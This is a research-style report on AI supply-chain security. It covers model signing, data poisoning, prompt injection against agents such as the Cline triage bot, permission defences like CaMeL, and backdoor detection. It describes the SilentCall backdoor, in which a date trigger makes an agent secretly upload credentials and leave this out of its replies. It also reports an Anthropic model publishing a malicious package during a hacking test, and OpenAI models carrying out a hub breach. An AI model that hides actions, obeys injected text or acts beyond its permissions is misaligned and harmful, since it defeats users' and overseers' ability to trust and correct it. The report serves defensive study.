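The recipient recalculates the hash from the downloaded files, checks the signature against it, and checks that the certificate names the expected publisher. A further proof shows that the signature is in the log. Users can use the log to confirm that they are getting the same version as everyone else, and publishers can use it to spot signatures they never made.

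Signing models would help when someone steals access to a publisher's account. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. A thief with a token could replace a model, but could not sign the replacement as the publisher without also controlling the publisher's Google or Microsoft login. Signatures would help against a compromised hub for the same reason. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that after the break-in of July 2026, the company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models. Users of unsigned models had to rely on this statement, whereas a signature made before the break-in would have let them check whether a model had changed.

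The recipient still has to know whose signature to expect. Whoever ran Open-OSS could have put a valid Open-OSS signature on the fake Privacy Filter. Meiklejohn and colleagues also suggest that hubs could vouch for publishers' identities themselves, which would make signing almost effortless. But if the certificate contained only an account name, someone who took over an abandoned name might be able to sign as its previous owner.

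Computing time is a weak reason not to sign models. On a server with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing a Llama model with 8 billion weights took about 1.5 seconds. The version with 405 billion weights, which takes up 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing.

### Few publishers sign, and few recipients check

At an industry meeting in September 2024, a participant said that verifying that a downloaded model comes from its claimed author and is unaltered was an open problem (*S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, 2025). The tools have since improved. According to tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026), the model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) reached version 1.0 in April 2025, with a common standard from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. OpenSSF (2025) explains that one signed list of hashes can cover datasets and other files along with the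 model.

Adoption is much less advanced. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models were signed this way. That figure doesn't cover the newer standard, which is meant to be easier. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue with the newer standard, but the signatures protect only customers who check them, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking them on download is still a manual step.

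Signatures also protect only the files they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes templates and configuration files while leaving the signed weights alone. Signing the whole bundle and checking it before use would prevent that attack, but this is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates as freely editable.

Bills of materials record more of a model's history. CycloneDX, a standard for listing software components, has a version for machine learning. A draft submitted to the IETF, which sets internet standards, would record hashes of the source weights, the quantized copy and the conversion tool. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined required a record linking the calibration data to the quantized copy made with it.

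Each adaptation needs a new entry. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning changes a model after its publisher has signed it, so someone must measure and sign it again. The lock firm should check the laboratory's signature before fine-tuning, record the hash of the base model, and sign the rounded file that goes into the lock.

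### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose the laboratory does all of this correctly, but an outsider has slipped poisoned photographs into its two million training pictures. The laboratory unknowingly trains the model on them, then signs and uploads it. When the firm downloads the model, every check passes because the model is authentic and has integrity. The model still opens the door for anyone who shows the trigger.

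Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that signing alone does not show what a model does or how its publisher made it. They propose that developers also publish a cryptographic commitment to their training data, a short code that fixes the dataset's contents without revealing them. If someone later identified a poisoned photograph, the developer could prove whether it was in the dataset while keeping the other photographs private.

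This would help with an investigation more than with prevention, because somebody has to know which photograph to ask about. A commitment to individual pictures would treat a slightly altered copy as a different picture, and it does not prove that the laboratory trained on the data it committed to. Methods for proving that exist, but some require handing over the training data, and Meiklejohn and colleagues report that none of the methods that keep the data private has yet been shown to be practical for large models.

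The signature becomes more useful once someone has found the backdoor. The laboratory can then announce the hash of the affected version, and every firm that recorded which base model it used can check whether it is affected. Until then, firms have to rely on testing the model's behavior.

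## What a deployed model is allowed to do

What a model is allowed to do limits the damage from both an undetected backdoor and an ordinary error. Suppose the lock firm's support chatbot handles 10,000 messages a month and wrongly recommends a refund for ten of them. The cost of those errors depends on who or what receives the recommendations.

| Where the wrong output goes | What limits the harm | Loss per month |
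|---|---|---|
| To an employee, who catches nine in ten | Her judgement | 1 × €60 = €60 |
| To a program that pays a fixed €60 refund | The fixed amount | 10 × €60 = €600 |
| To an agent that can send up to €5,000 to any account | The payment limit | Up to 10 × €5,000 = €50,000 |

An agent is a model that acts through tools, which are software functions for tasks such as sending email, editing files or making payments. All three rows have the same model and error rate, so the whole difference comes from the permissions.

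*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) grades unnecessary tool calls by whether anyone can undo them and whom they affect, because not all harm can be measured in money. The weights are based on judgement rather than measurement. Reading the wrong one of the user's own files has a weight of 1. A reversible action that affects someone else has a weight of 3, an irreversible one that affects only the user 9, and an irreversible one that affects other people or money 27.

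### Text that becomes an instruction

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it reads as one stream of text. Nothing in the stream reliably marks which parts to obey. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction into an email, web page or file, and the model treats it as a genuine request.

Suppose someone messages the lock firm's chatbot and tells it to send them other customers' door codes. The chatbot can reveal the codes if it can search the customer database, but with no access to them it can only give a strange reply. Tool access therefore makes the same attack more harmful. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) calls such agents "confused deputies", a term for programs that outsiders trick into using authority the outsiders lack. The malicious chat templates that targeted coding agents exploited the same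 weakness, but the instruction came with the model file.

How often injection works depends heavily on the test. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully crafted attacks led agents to misuse their permissions 90.55% of the time on average when the agents chose each step after seeing the result of the last one, and 79.05% of the time when they planned their steps first. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model with no added defence resisted every attack in a selection of existing test cases but fell for 17.5% of newly written ones, so a perfect score on a familiar test is weak evidence of safety.

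Making models more capable does not solve the problem and may make it worse. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* found that more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they are better at following complex instructions. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) also found that, within two families of open models, injections succeeded more often against the larger ones.

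### How a public comment box led to a publishing key

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports posted on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report. The report's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands on the machine it was using.

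The agent seemed to have few permissions. According to the company's account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), it could read the source code and write on problem reports but could not change the code. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the job that published new versions every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could leave altered files there and, when the publishing job loaded them, steal that job's keys.

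Security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the flaw and described it in *Clinejection*. Khan reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026, but the company acted only after Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong key when it replaced its credentials. On 17 February, someone used the still-active key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours.

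The attacker could have used the stolen publishing key to release something much worse, but Rizwan reports that nobody took user data. The altered version only added OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, to users' computers. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, which may differ from the number of machines affected. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low, partly because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service.

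The attacker probably got in through the agent. In a copy of Cline's project, Khan got Claude to run planted code on every attempt. Khan also found signs that someone had tampered with the real project's temporary files around the start of February, but could not establish how that person got in.

### A tool call that the agent never mentions

A dishonest publisher can put the instruction in the model's weights instead of injecting text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted one in two open Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights. They made two copies of conversations in which an agent does software tasks by running commands. One copy of each conversation had a date before 2026 and was otherwise unchanged. The other had a date in 2026 and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. The address did not exist, and the team attacked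 no real system.

After fine-tuning on both sets, the models ran the extra command in at least 99.6% of test conversations dated 2026 and in at most 0.6% of those with earlier dates. At the standard setting, their replies never mentioned it. When the team put the same command and its result into the unaltered model's conversations, that model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies, so the training caused the omission. The models learned to omit the upload without being rewarded for it, because the team had copied their training replies from the clean conversations, which had no upload to mention.

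The attack needed more poisoned examples than the 250 documents that taught models to write gibberish. In 161 training runs on the smaller model, it never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did with about 1,000 or more. As Souly and colleagues found, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the models also ran the command without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice.

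Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. Across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-weight models scored within a point of the original. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored about six points below their original, but a model fine-tuned only on the clean conversations dropped slightly more, so the lower scores were not evidence of poisoning. The four benchmarks that covered safety, bias and factual accuracy didn't distinguish poisoned models from clean ones either.

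A monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs caught every upload. Its first stage, a small classifier, also flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. Passing the most serious alerts to a second model, which read the conversation, cut the false alarm rate to 1.73% and added about half a second per call on average. An agent that makes 500 legitimate calls a day would trigger about 9 false alarms instead of 82.

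All this evidence comes from one family of models, one trigger and one harmful command. The perfect detection rate therefore shows that the monitor recognises that command in many conversations, but an attacker could choose a less obvious one. Like hostile code in a model file, the command would steal nothing from an isolated computer that held no credentials.

### Apps with ordinary security holes

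Many people use models through apps on a hub. Each app combines a model with a web page and the code that connects them. Gu and colleagues, who found the colliding web addresses described earlier, scanned 972,546 public apps on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. They checked samples of some results by hand.

| Problem | Scanner's count | What the count establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Keys or passwords left in code or app files | 4,846 apps | The team relied on an existing scanner |
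| Secrets written to activity logs | 936 apps | 94 of 500 checked were real |
| User input that might run as a command | 1,442 places in code | 83 of 300 checked were real |
| Outdated versions of Gradio, a tool for building web pages | 139,475 apps | The version has a known flaw, which may not be exploitable in every app |

If the samples are representative, about 180 apps actually wrote secrets to their logs, and about 400 of the flagged places in code were exploitable. Both numbers are small next to nearly a million apps, but the hubs made the leaks worse. Hugging Face showed the button for viewing a public app's logs only to the app's developer, but any user could request the logs directly. The 936 developers had stored their secrets as the hub recommended.

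Copying spreads these mistakes. One of Replicate's own apps contained an access key for the company's Hugging Face account, and the same key was also in the files of 76 other apps. The team also found 27 apps with signs of a backdoor in their code, at least one of which another user had copied. Almost 439,000 apps had web addresses that an attacker might claim after a deletion, but only nine of the 152 outside websites found to display such apps were open to this attack.

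None of these problems is a flaw in a model. Gu and colleagues left prompt injection out of their study. Neither retraining a model nor making it error-free would stop someone from using a leaked key. The remedies are ordinary software security measures, such as replacing the key, updating Gradio and keeping logs private.

### Giving an agent only what the task needs

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends withdrawing those permissions afterwards. After the attack, Cline decided that any future agents of this kind would have read-only access and could not run commands.

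Allowing or blocking whole tools is often too crude. In a test task used by Sharma and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the rent payment to 1,200. An attacker's text in the notice tells the agent to redirect another regular payment to the attacker. Both actions use the same tool, so a defence has to check the call's details, such as the recipient and amount. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that such checks substantially reduced these attacks without making the agent less useful, though they moderately increased running time.

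Writing good rules is difficult, though. *Progent* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes rules for each task and ordinary code enforces them. When Sharma and colleagues tested it on the rent task, it allowed the correct amount, but also 12,000, 0 and 0.01. CaMeL, a stricter system, refused all four amounts, including the correct one, perhaps because the new rent came from an untrusted notice. A third system, Permission Assistant, allowed only the correct amount.

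Tighter permissions do not always make an agent less useful. Across 97 tasks, two of the defences left almost the same amount of unnecessary privilege open, but the agent completed 37 percentage points more tasks under the slightly tighter one.

### Keeping the request apart from the data

CaMeL separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. A model writes a program from the user's request before it sees any outside text. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks whether the agent may use that value as the program specifies.

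Xu and colleagues compared CaMeL and Progent with their own system, CapLite, on 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion weights or fewer.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

Before the agent reads outside text, CapLite fixes the list of actions it can take that change anything. Each recipient, amount and destination must also appear in the user's request. If the user writes "pay Alice €50", an injected instruction cannot change the payment to €900 for Mallory. But if the user writes "pay the attached bill", the amount appears only in the bill, so CapLite asks the user to confirm it. Each such question counted as a failure in the test, and these questions made up 8% to 12% of the failures.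 CapLite also does not restrict the text of messages, so an injection could still put false information into an email to the right person.

Much of the lost usefulness came from the small models. CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of attempts. But on two of the models that wrote them reliably, CaMeL completed 12 to 14 percentage points more tasks under attack than CapLite. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds that CaMeL needs a description of what each tool returns, because it writes its program before seeing any results. Developers can write these descriptions once, in advance.

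A weaker defence can be a better choice for some users. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL let through 2.5% of the new attacks and had a usefulness score of 27.5%. PromptArmor, which tries to find and remove injected text, let through 7.5% and scored 90%. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with a test of only 40 cases, so PromptArmor may have let through just two more attacks than CaMeL.

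Separating instructions from data also requires permission checks to stop attacks. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its checks switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness fell sharply. The paper reports that another system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without such a loss, so the trade-off may be avoidable. But no system can fully separate instructions from data when a user asks an agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

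### Walls with a shared hallway

Isolation limits what an agent can reach after it has gone wrong, but anything that two isolated systems share can undo that protection. Cline's agent and its publishing job shared temporary files. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports a similar flaw in ChatGPT, which ran code for different accounts in separate containers but let all of them use one internal service for installing software. Code in one container could use that service to leave messages for code in another.

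The security firm Check Point Research used those notes in a demonstration. Once the victim opened a prepared prompt or shared conversation, ChatGPT picked up hidden instructions from the service, read the victim's Gmail messages and left them on the service for the attacker, while answering an ordinary question. The amount of data at risk depended on which apps each user had connected. OpenAI has since blocked this method.

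The lock firm could restrict its chatbot to the current customer's record and have it draft refunds for an employee to approve. The chatbot should rarely ask for approval, since Pallakonda and colleagues warn that people who review every tool call tend to switch to automatic approval once the agent has been right for a while. If it makes 500 tool calls a day and only the three refunds need approval, the employee can review those three carefully.

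## How far one flaw spreads and how often it is exploited

Tight permissions limit the damage a flawed model can do inside one firm. The total harm also depends on how many firms have the flaw and how many of those an attacker can reach and chooses to attack.

A system is exposed to a flaw when it contains the flawed component. The flaw is exploitable in that system if an attacker can reach the component and use the flaw to cause harm, and it has been exploited once someone has done so. Suppose the lock firm has a program with a known flaw on ten computers, and outsiders can send messages to two of them. All ten are exposed, but the flaw is exploitable on only two. If an attacker has used it to take over one of those two, that is one case of exploitation. Most large counts in this field measure exposure, which is the easiest of the three to observe from outside.

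### Adding up the chances

The expected number of affected systems is a sum over everyone who uses the flawed component:

expected number affected = sum over users of (chance of inheriting the flaw × chance that an attacker can reach it × chance that someone attacks)

The second chance assumes that the user has the flaw, and the third assumes that an attacker can reach it. Three hypothetical users show how much the later factors matter.

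| User | Inherits the flaw | Attacker can reach it | Someone attacks | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with a public app | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Firm with an internal tool | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Student who never opens the file | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 users of each kind, 260 systems would have the flaw, but attackers would affect only about five.

Reusing a model exposes more users to its flaws. It can also raise the chance of attack, because an attacker who would ignore a flaw in one firm's private model may prepare an attack that works on 200 firms. Suppose each of 200 firms has a 1% chance of a serious flaw and attackers can reach half of the flawed systems. If sharing a model raises the chance of attack from 2% to 20%, the expected number of firms affected rises from 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02 to 0.2. A popular model may also attract more people who look for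 flaws and report them, which would lower the 1% chance of a serious flaw.

Sharing a base model also makes failures coincide. If the 200 firms train separate models, each with a 1% chance of the flaw, two firms have it on average, and the chance that 20 or more have it at once is less than one in a trillion. If they all adapt one base model with the same 1% chance of a flaw, and the flaw always survives adaptation, the average is still two, but there is a 1% chance that all 200 firms have the flaw and a 99% chance that none do.

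### Where flagged models turn up

In January 2026, a database run by the security firm Protect AI listed 16,977 models on Hugging Face as vulnerable, mostly based on automatic scans. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar searched for those models in four places.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
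| GitHub projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Apps hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

The model distilbert-student, which classifies text in several languages as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. Nguyen, Le and Babar found 594 mentions of it in 449 repositories, including that of Activepieces, an open-source automation tool. Five repositories publish container images (packaged copies of a program with everything it needs to run) that include the model. It also appears in 82 hosted apps, and developers have fine-tuned it into 24 other models, which had 11,925 downloads between them.

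The scanner flagged distilbert-student because its pickle-based file might run code when loaded. Only four of the 24 derived models had moved to the safer safetensors format. Hugging Face had not scanned most of the others, but several had triggered pickle warnings. Nguyen, Le and Babar take these warnings as a sign that the vulnerability may have spread. A more ordinary explanation is that saving a fine-tuned model normally writes a new file from the weights in memory, which would reuse the risky format without copying any hostile instructions from the original file.

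Fine-tuning doesn't seem to be the main source of the flags either. Of the 3,765 flagged models with a named parent model, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged.

### What the counts leave open

The flagged model with the most mentions (976, across 350 repositories) is a tiny test file published by Hugging Face. Developers use it mainly in automated tests, so those mentions are weak evidence about the products customers run.

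Many of the flags may also be wrong. JFrog (2025) examined every model that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of the warnings false alarms. Many arose because scanners flagged a common Python function without checking how the file used it. One user followed an official tutorial and got a warning about an ordinary file of training settings (Hugging Face forum, *This model has one file that has been marked as unsafe*). The database also includes material made for testing scanners, such as a repository that Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models* lists as unsafe.

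If 96% of the 16,977 flags were wrong, about 680 would be right. This is only an illustration, because JFrog studied a different set of warnings and sells a competing scanner. JFrog also found threats that had been missed, including a model marked safe that fetched and loaded a second, malicious model. Correcting the list would therefore probably remove many entries and add some.

Even a correct flag doesn't show that anyone ran the code, because a program can mention a model in a menu, or ask Hugging Face's servers to run it, without loading the file itself. To better assess exploitability, Nguyen, Le and Babar examined 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a potentially unsafe way, and 553 of these matched the specific problem in the flag. For 272 of them, the loading function offered no safeguard, and for 261,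 the developer had turned a safeguard off or not mentioned it. None of the recurring code patterns checked the model's hash or signature.

The 554 cases are a better guide to exposure than the 21,313 mentions, but some of them are safe. A developer who doesn't mention a safeguard gets the framework's default, which may be safe. For example, 16 of the 554 cases are Keras programs that don't mention safe mode, which is on by default. The search also missed private code and any program that assembles a model's name while running. Nguyen, Le and Babar describe their figures as an approximation of potential exposure, and they did not look for attacks.

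### An insecure function copied between programs

Flaws can also spread through the programs that run models. An inference server loads a model and answers requests, often by passing messages between several computers. In 2024, Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack received some of these messages through a convenience function in ZeroMQ, a messaging library. The function passed every message it received to pickle, and the server did not check who had sent it, so anyone who could send the server a message could run code on it.

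Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that the firm then found nearly identical vulnerable code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max, all of which run models for other software. The evidence of copying is clearest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Max had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Developers of the other programs may have made the same mistake independently, since the ZeroMQ function is convenient and its documentation gives little warning.

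Copied code is harder to repair than a shared library because one update to the library can fix every program that uses it. Meta's fix did not repair vLLM, which got its own fix seven months later. NVIDIA and Modular fixed their programs in May and June 2025. When Oligo published its account in November, SGLang had only an incomplete fix and Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve had none.

Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. These connections are not necessarily vulnerable, because many other programs use ZeroMQ and a server may run a fixed version. Oligo showed that the flaw can be exploited by demonstrating attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max, but it reported no victims. The flaw's severity is also uncertain, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two scores for the original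 Meta flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A firm that uses two models and acts only when they agree is less protected if the models tend to fail on the same inputs. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. That rises to 5% if the second model fails on half of the inputs the first gets wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 language models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was 7.6 percentage points higher for models with the same architecture and 6.6 points higher for models from the same company, after allowing for other differences.

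The 7.6 points don't measure the effect of a common base model, because models can share an architecture without sharing any weights. A second leaderboard has a more direct example, in which a Llama model that handles images and the text-only Llama family it builds on gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with an average of 60% for all pairs.

Models from separate companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. Overlapping training data is one likely cause. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so buying the best model from each of two suppliers may protect less than it seems to.

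Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to select a quarter of the same applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. That figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers' choices had been independent, and 75% if all 20 had used the same model. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than sharing one model would have, but far more than independent choices would have.

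These are ordinary errors, and two models that get the same exam question wrong aren't necessarily vulnerable to the same attack. The earlier experiments on transfer from base models to derived models are better evidence about attacks. The exam results are more relevant to accidents, such as a confusing input that causes both a product and its backup to fail.

### Why a withdrawn model stays in use

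The publisher of a flawed model has no list of who holds copies. Removing the model from Hugging Face prevents new downloads from that page, but it leaves copies on developers' disks, in container images and on other sites. For example, Clarifai's *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments* page offers distilbert-student, and GitCode's *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiment* page mirrors a different Hugging Face model.

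A hash can identify exact copies of a withdrawn model but not versions that were fine-tuned or had their weights rounded, so finding those requires knowing which models came from it. Deleting the publisher's whole account can make matters worse, because an attacker may be able to claim the abandoned name.

Warnings can also arrive late. Research cited in Nguyen and colleagues' study of developers' discussions found delays of up to 392 days before problems appeared in formal vulnerability databases. After attackers tampered with the Ultralytics package, the developers of ComfyUI and comic-translate, which depended on it, noticed hidden cryptocurrency mining in their own applications and reported it themselves.

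Developers of ordinary software have tools that warn them when a program uses a package with a known flaw. Nguyen, Le and Babar found no mature equivalent for models. They propose putting a warning in the functions that download models from Hugging Face. Many frameworks rely on the same few functions, so a small change could reach many developers. But the warning would need a much lower false-alarm rate than JFrog found, and it wouldn't appear when a program loads a copy from its own disk.

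### Do real attackers calculate gradients?

Many of the attacks on image models described earlier rely on gradients, which show how to change each pixel to push the model towards a chosen answer. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that attackers usually have easier options. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

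In July 2022, a commercial detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Most differed from anything in the detector's training data. Researchers looked closely at some of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

A contest in 2021 gave similar evidence. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could query but not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team also submitted last, so it may have spent more working time to use fewer queries. Apruzzese and colleagues, who included researchers at Meta and Norton, complain that academic papers rarely account for such effort. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences,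 only three gave any cost in money.

Real systems also hinder attackers in other ways. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to block large-scale probing. The response is also delayed, so a spammer may not learn which attempt worked.

The evidence has gaps, and the team concedes that it cannot yet prove its claim. The 9,000 phishing pages were ones the detector was unsure about, so they would not have included a carefully optimised page that it confidently accepted. An incident database also includes only attacks that somebody recognised and reported.

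Attackers can also exploit the same weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could create an adversarial example by trying random changes and keeping the best ones. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore make a stronger case about which methods attackers use than about whether the models are safe.

In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated the claim that there was no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors. It argued that attackers lack access to the weights and can't freely query the detector. That reasoning is weaker for a product built on a public base model, because anyone can download most of its weights.

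The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the argument that attackers have easier options than exploiting deep learning weaknesses. According to the companies' accounts, summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), OpenAI's models took about 17,600 actions over five days, using exposed passwords, a previously unknown flaw in a package server and a flaw in the software that processed datasets. They did not need to fool an image classifier or poison anyone's weights. However, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills at the time, so the task favoured ordinary software flaws.

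AI may make gradient attacks cheaper without making them the attacker's first choice. Suppose preparing one costs €5,000 of expert time and finding a leaked password costs €500. If AI cuts both costs by 90%, the gradient attack costs €500 and the password only €50. But an attacker who faces a well-secured system with no leaked passwords may now decide the gradient attack is worth trying.

### Which attacks have had real victims

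Matsuoka distinguishes between controlled experiments, flaws observed in real software, and confirmed attacks. The table classifies the mechanisms described so far in a similar way.

| Mechanism | Strongest public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hostile code in model files or loading scripts | Attackers have distributed it, most recently in GGUF models with a hidden trojan |
| Imitating a trusted publisher | Attackers have done it, as with the fake Privacy Filter |
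| Tampering with a genuine AI package | Attackers have done it, as with Ultralytics |
| Injecting instructions into an agent's input | Probably how an attacker got Cline's publishing key |
| Claiming abandoned account names | Researchers did it on live cloud services |
| Pickle flaw copied between inference servers | Researchers demonstrated it on real software |
| Altering images to fool a model | Windows Hello had a vulnerability of this kind, with no known exploitation |
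| Backdoors in weights, including those that appear after fine-tuning, compression or merging | Experiments |
| Base models altered to leak fine-tuning data | Experiments |
| Traits passed on through generated data | Experiments |

The confirmed attacks mostly use methods criminals already knew from ordinary software. Code in a model file can steal passwords as soon as someone loads the file. A backdoor in the weights helps an attacker only if a victim deploys the model somewhere valuable and the attacker can supply the trigger.

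Confirmed malicious files can still be rare among the files available. Matsuoka cites a study of 98,380 public skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The researchers confirmed that 157 were malicious, about one in 630, and linked more than half of them to a single attacker.

During a test of hacking ability, one of Anthropic's models mistook the real internet for a simulation and published a malicious package under a name mentioned in its instructions. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Unlike the download counts for malicious models, that figure excludes downloads that were never run.

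Published research is a poor guide to how often each attack happens. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, warns that its counts reflect what researchers have written about rather than how common the attacks are. Researchers can plant a backdoor in a model and publish the result even if no criminal has tried the attack.

The lack of confirmed attacks through poisoned weights is weaker evidence that such attacks are rare than a similar lack of confirmed trojan attacks would be. Investigators can find a trojan's code on a victim's computer, but a backdoored model's wrong answer may look like an ordinary mistake. If each attack had a one-in-ten chance of being recognised, there would be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten attacks would all go unrecognised.

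## Whether a recipient can detect a planted behaviour

Victims may never recognise a backdoor attack, so a firm would do better to find any backdoor before using a model. It could try to find an unknown trigger, determine whether someone altered the model, or remove any planted behaviour without finding it.

A firm could reliably detect a planted trigger and still not know which part of the model to repair. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models in which a fixed phrase switched the output from English to French or German. Some internal features identified prompts containing the phrase almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch.

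### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose one in a million ordinary inputs contains the trigger. If the firm runs 10,000 random tests, the chance that at least one of them contains it is

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

The firm would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. An attacker can also choose a much rarer trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. A test made of 100 random tokens has 98 places where a given phrase could appear, so even a million such tests have less than a one-in-a-million chance of including that phrase. If a test did include it, one wrong answer in 10,000 would lower the model's score by only 0.01 percentage points.

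Real backdoors are often less precise than the one in the example above. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful responses. If 1,000 other phrases worked in that example, the chance that a million tests would find at least one would rise to about 0.08%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble later use. A date in 2026 triggered SilentCall, the agent backdoor that uploaded credentials. A tester who gave the model the real date would never have triggered it in 2025, but would have done so in every test the following year. Varying the date, the user's location and the available tools may therefore be more useful than adding thousands of similar questions.

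### A backdoor that no practical test can find

Better tests can't detect planted behaviour in every case. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to secretly change any applicant's result by making a tiny edit to the application. The bank can run any test that finishes in a practical amount of time.

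"Black-box" and "white-box" describe the bank's access to the model, since the company made it. White-box access here includes the training data as well as the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that hiding a backdoor from a white-box inspector is strictly harder, because that inspector can also run every black-box test.

The black-box proof applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model and keeps the signing key. The checker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid.

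The attacker could store a 256-bit signature in a photograph by using the last bit of 256 pixels, which changes each pixel by at most one brightness level. If only one signature is valid for each picture, a random picture has one chance in 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, of setting off the backdoor. Ordinary camera noise would change those bits, so this simple version suits uploaded files better than the office lock. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest error-correcting codes to make it less fragile.

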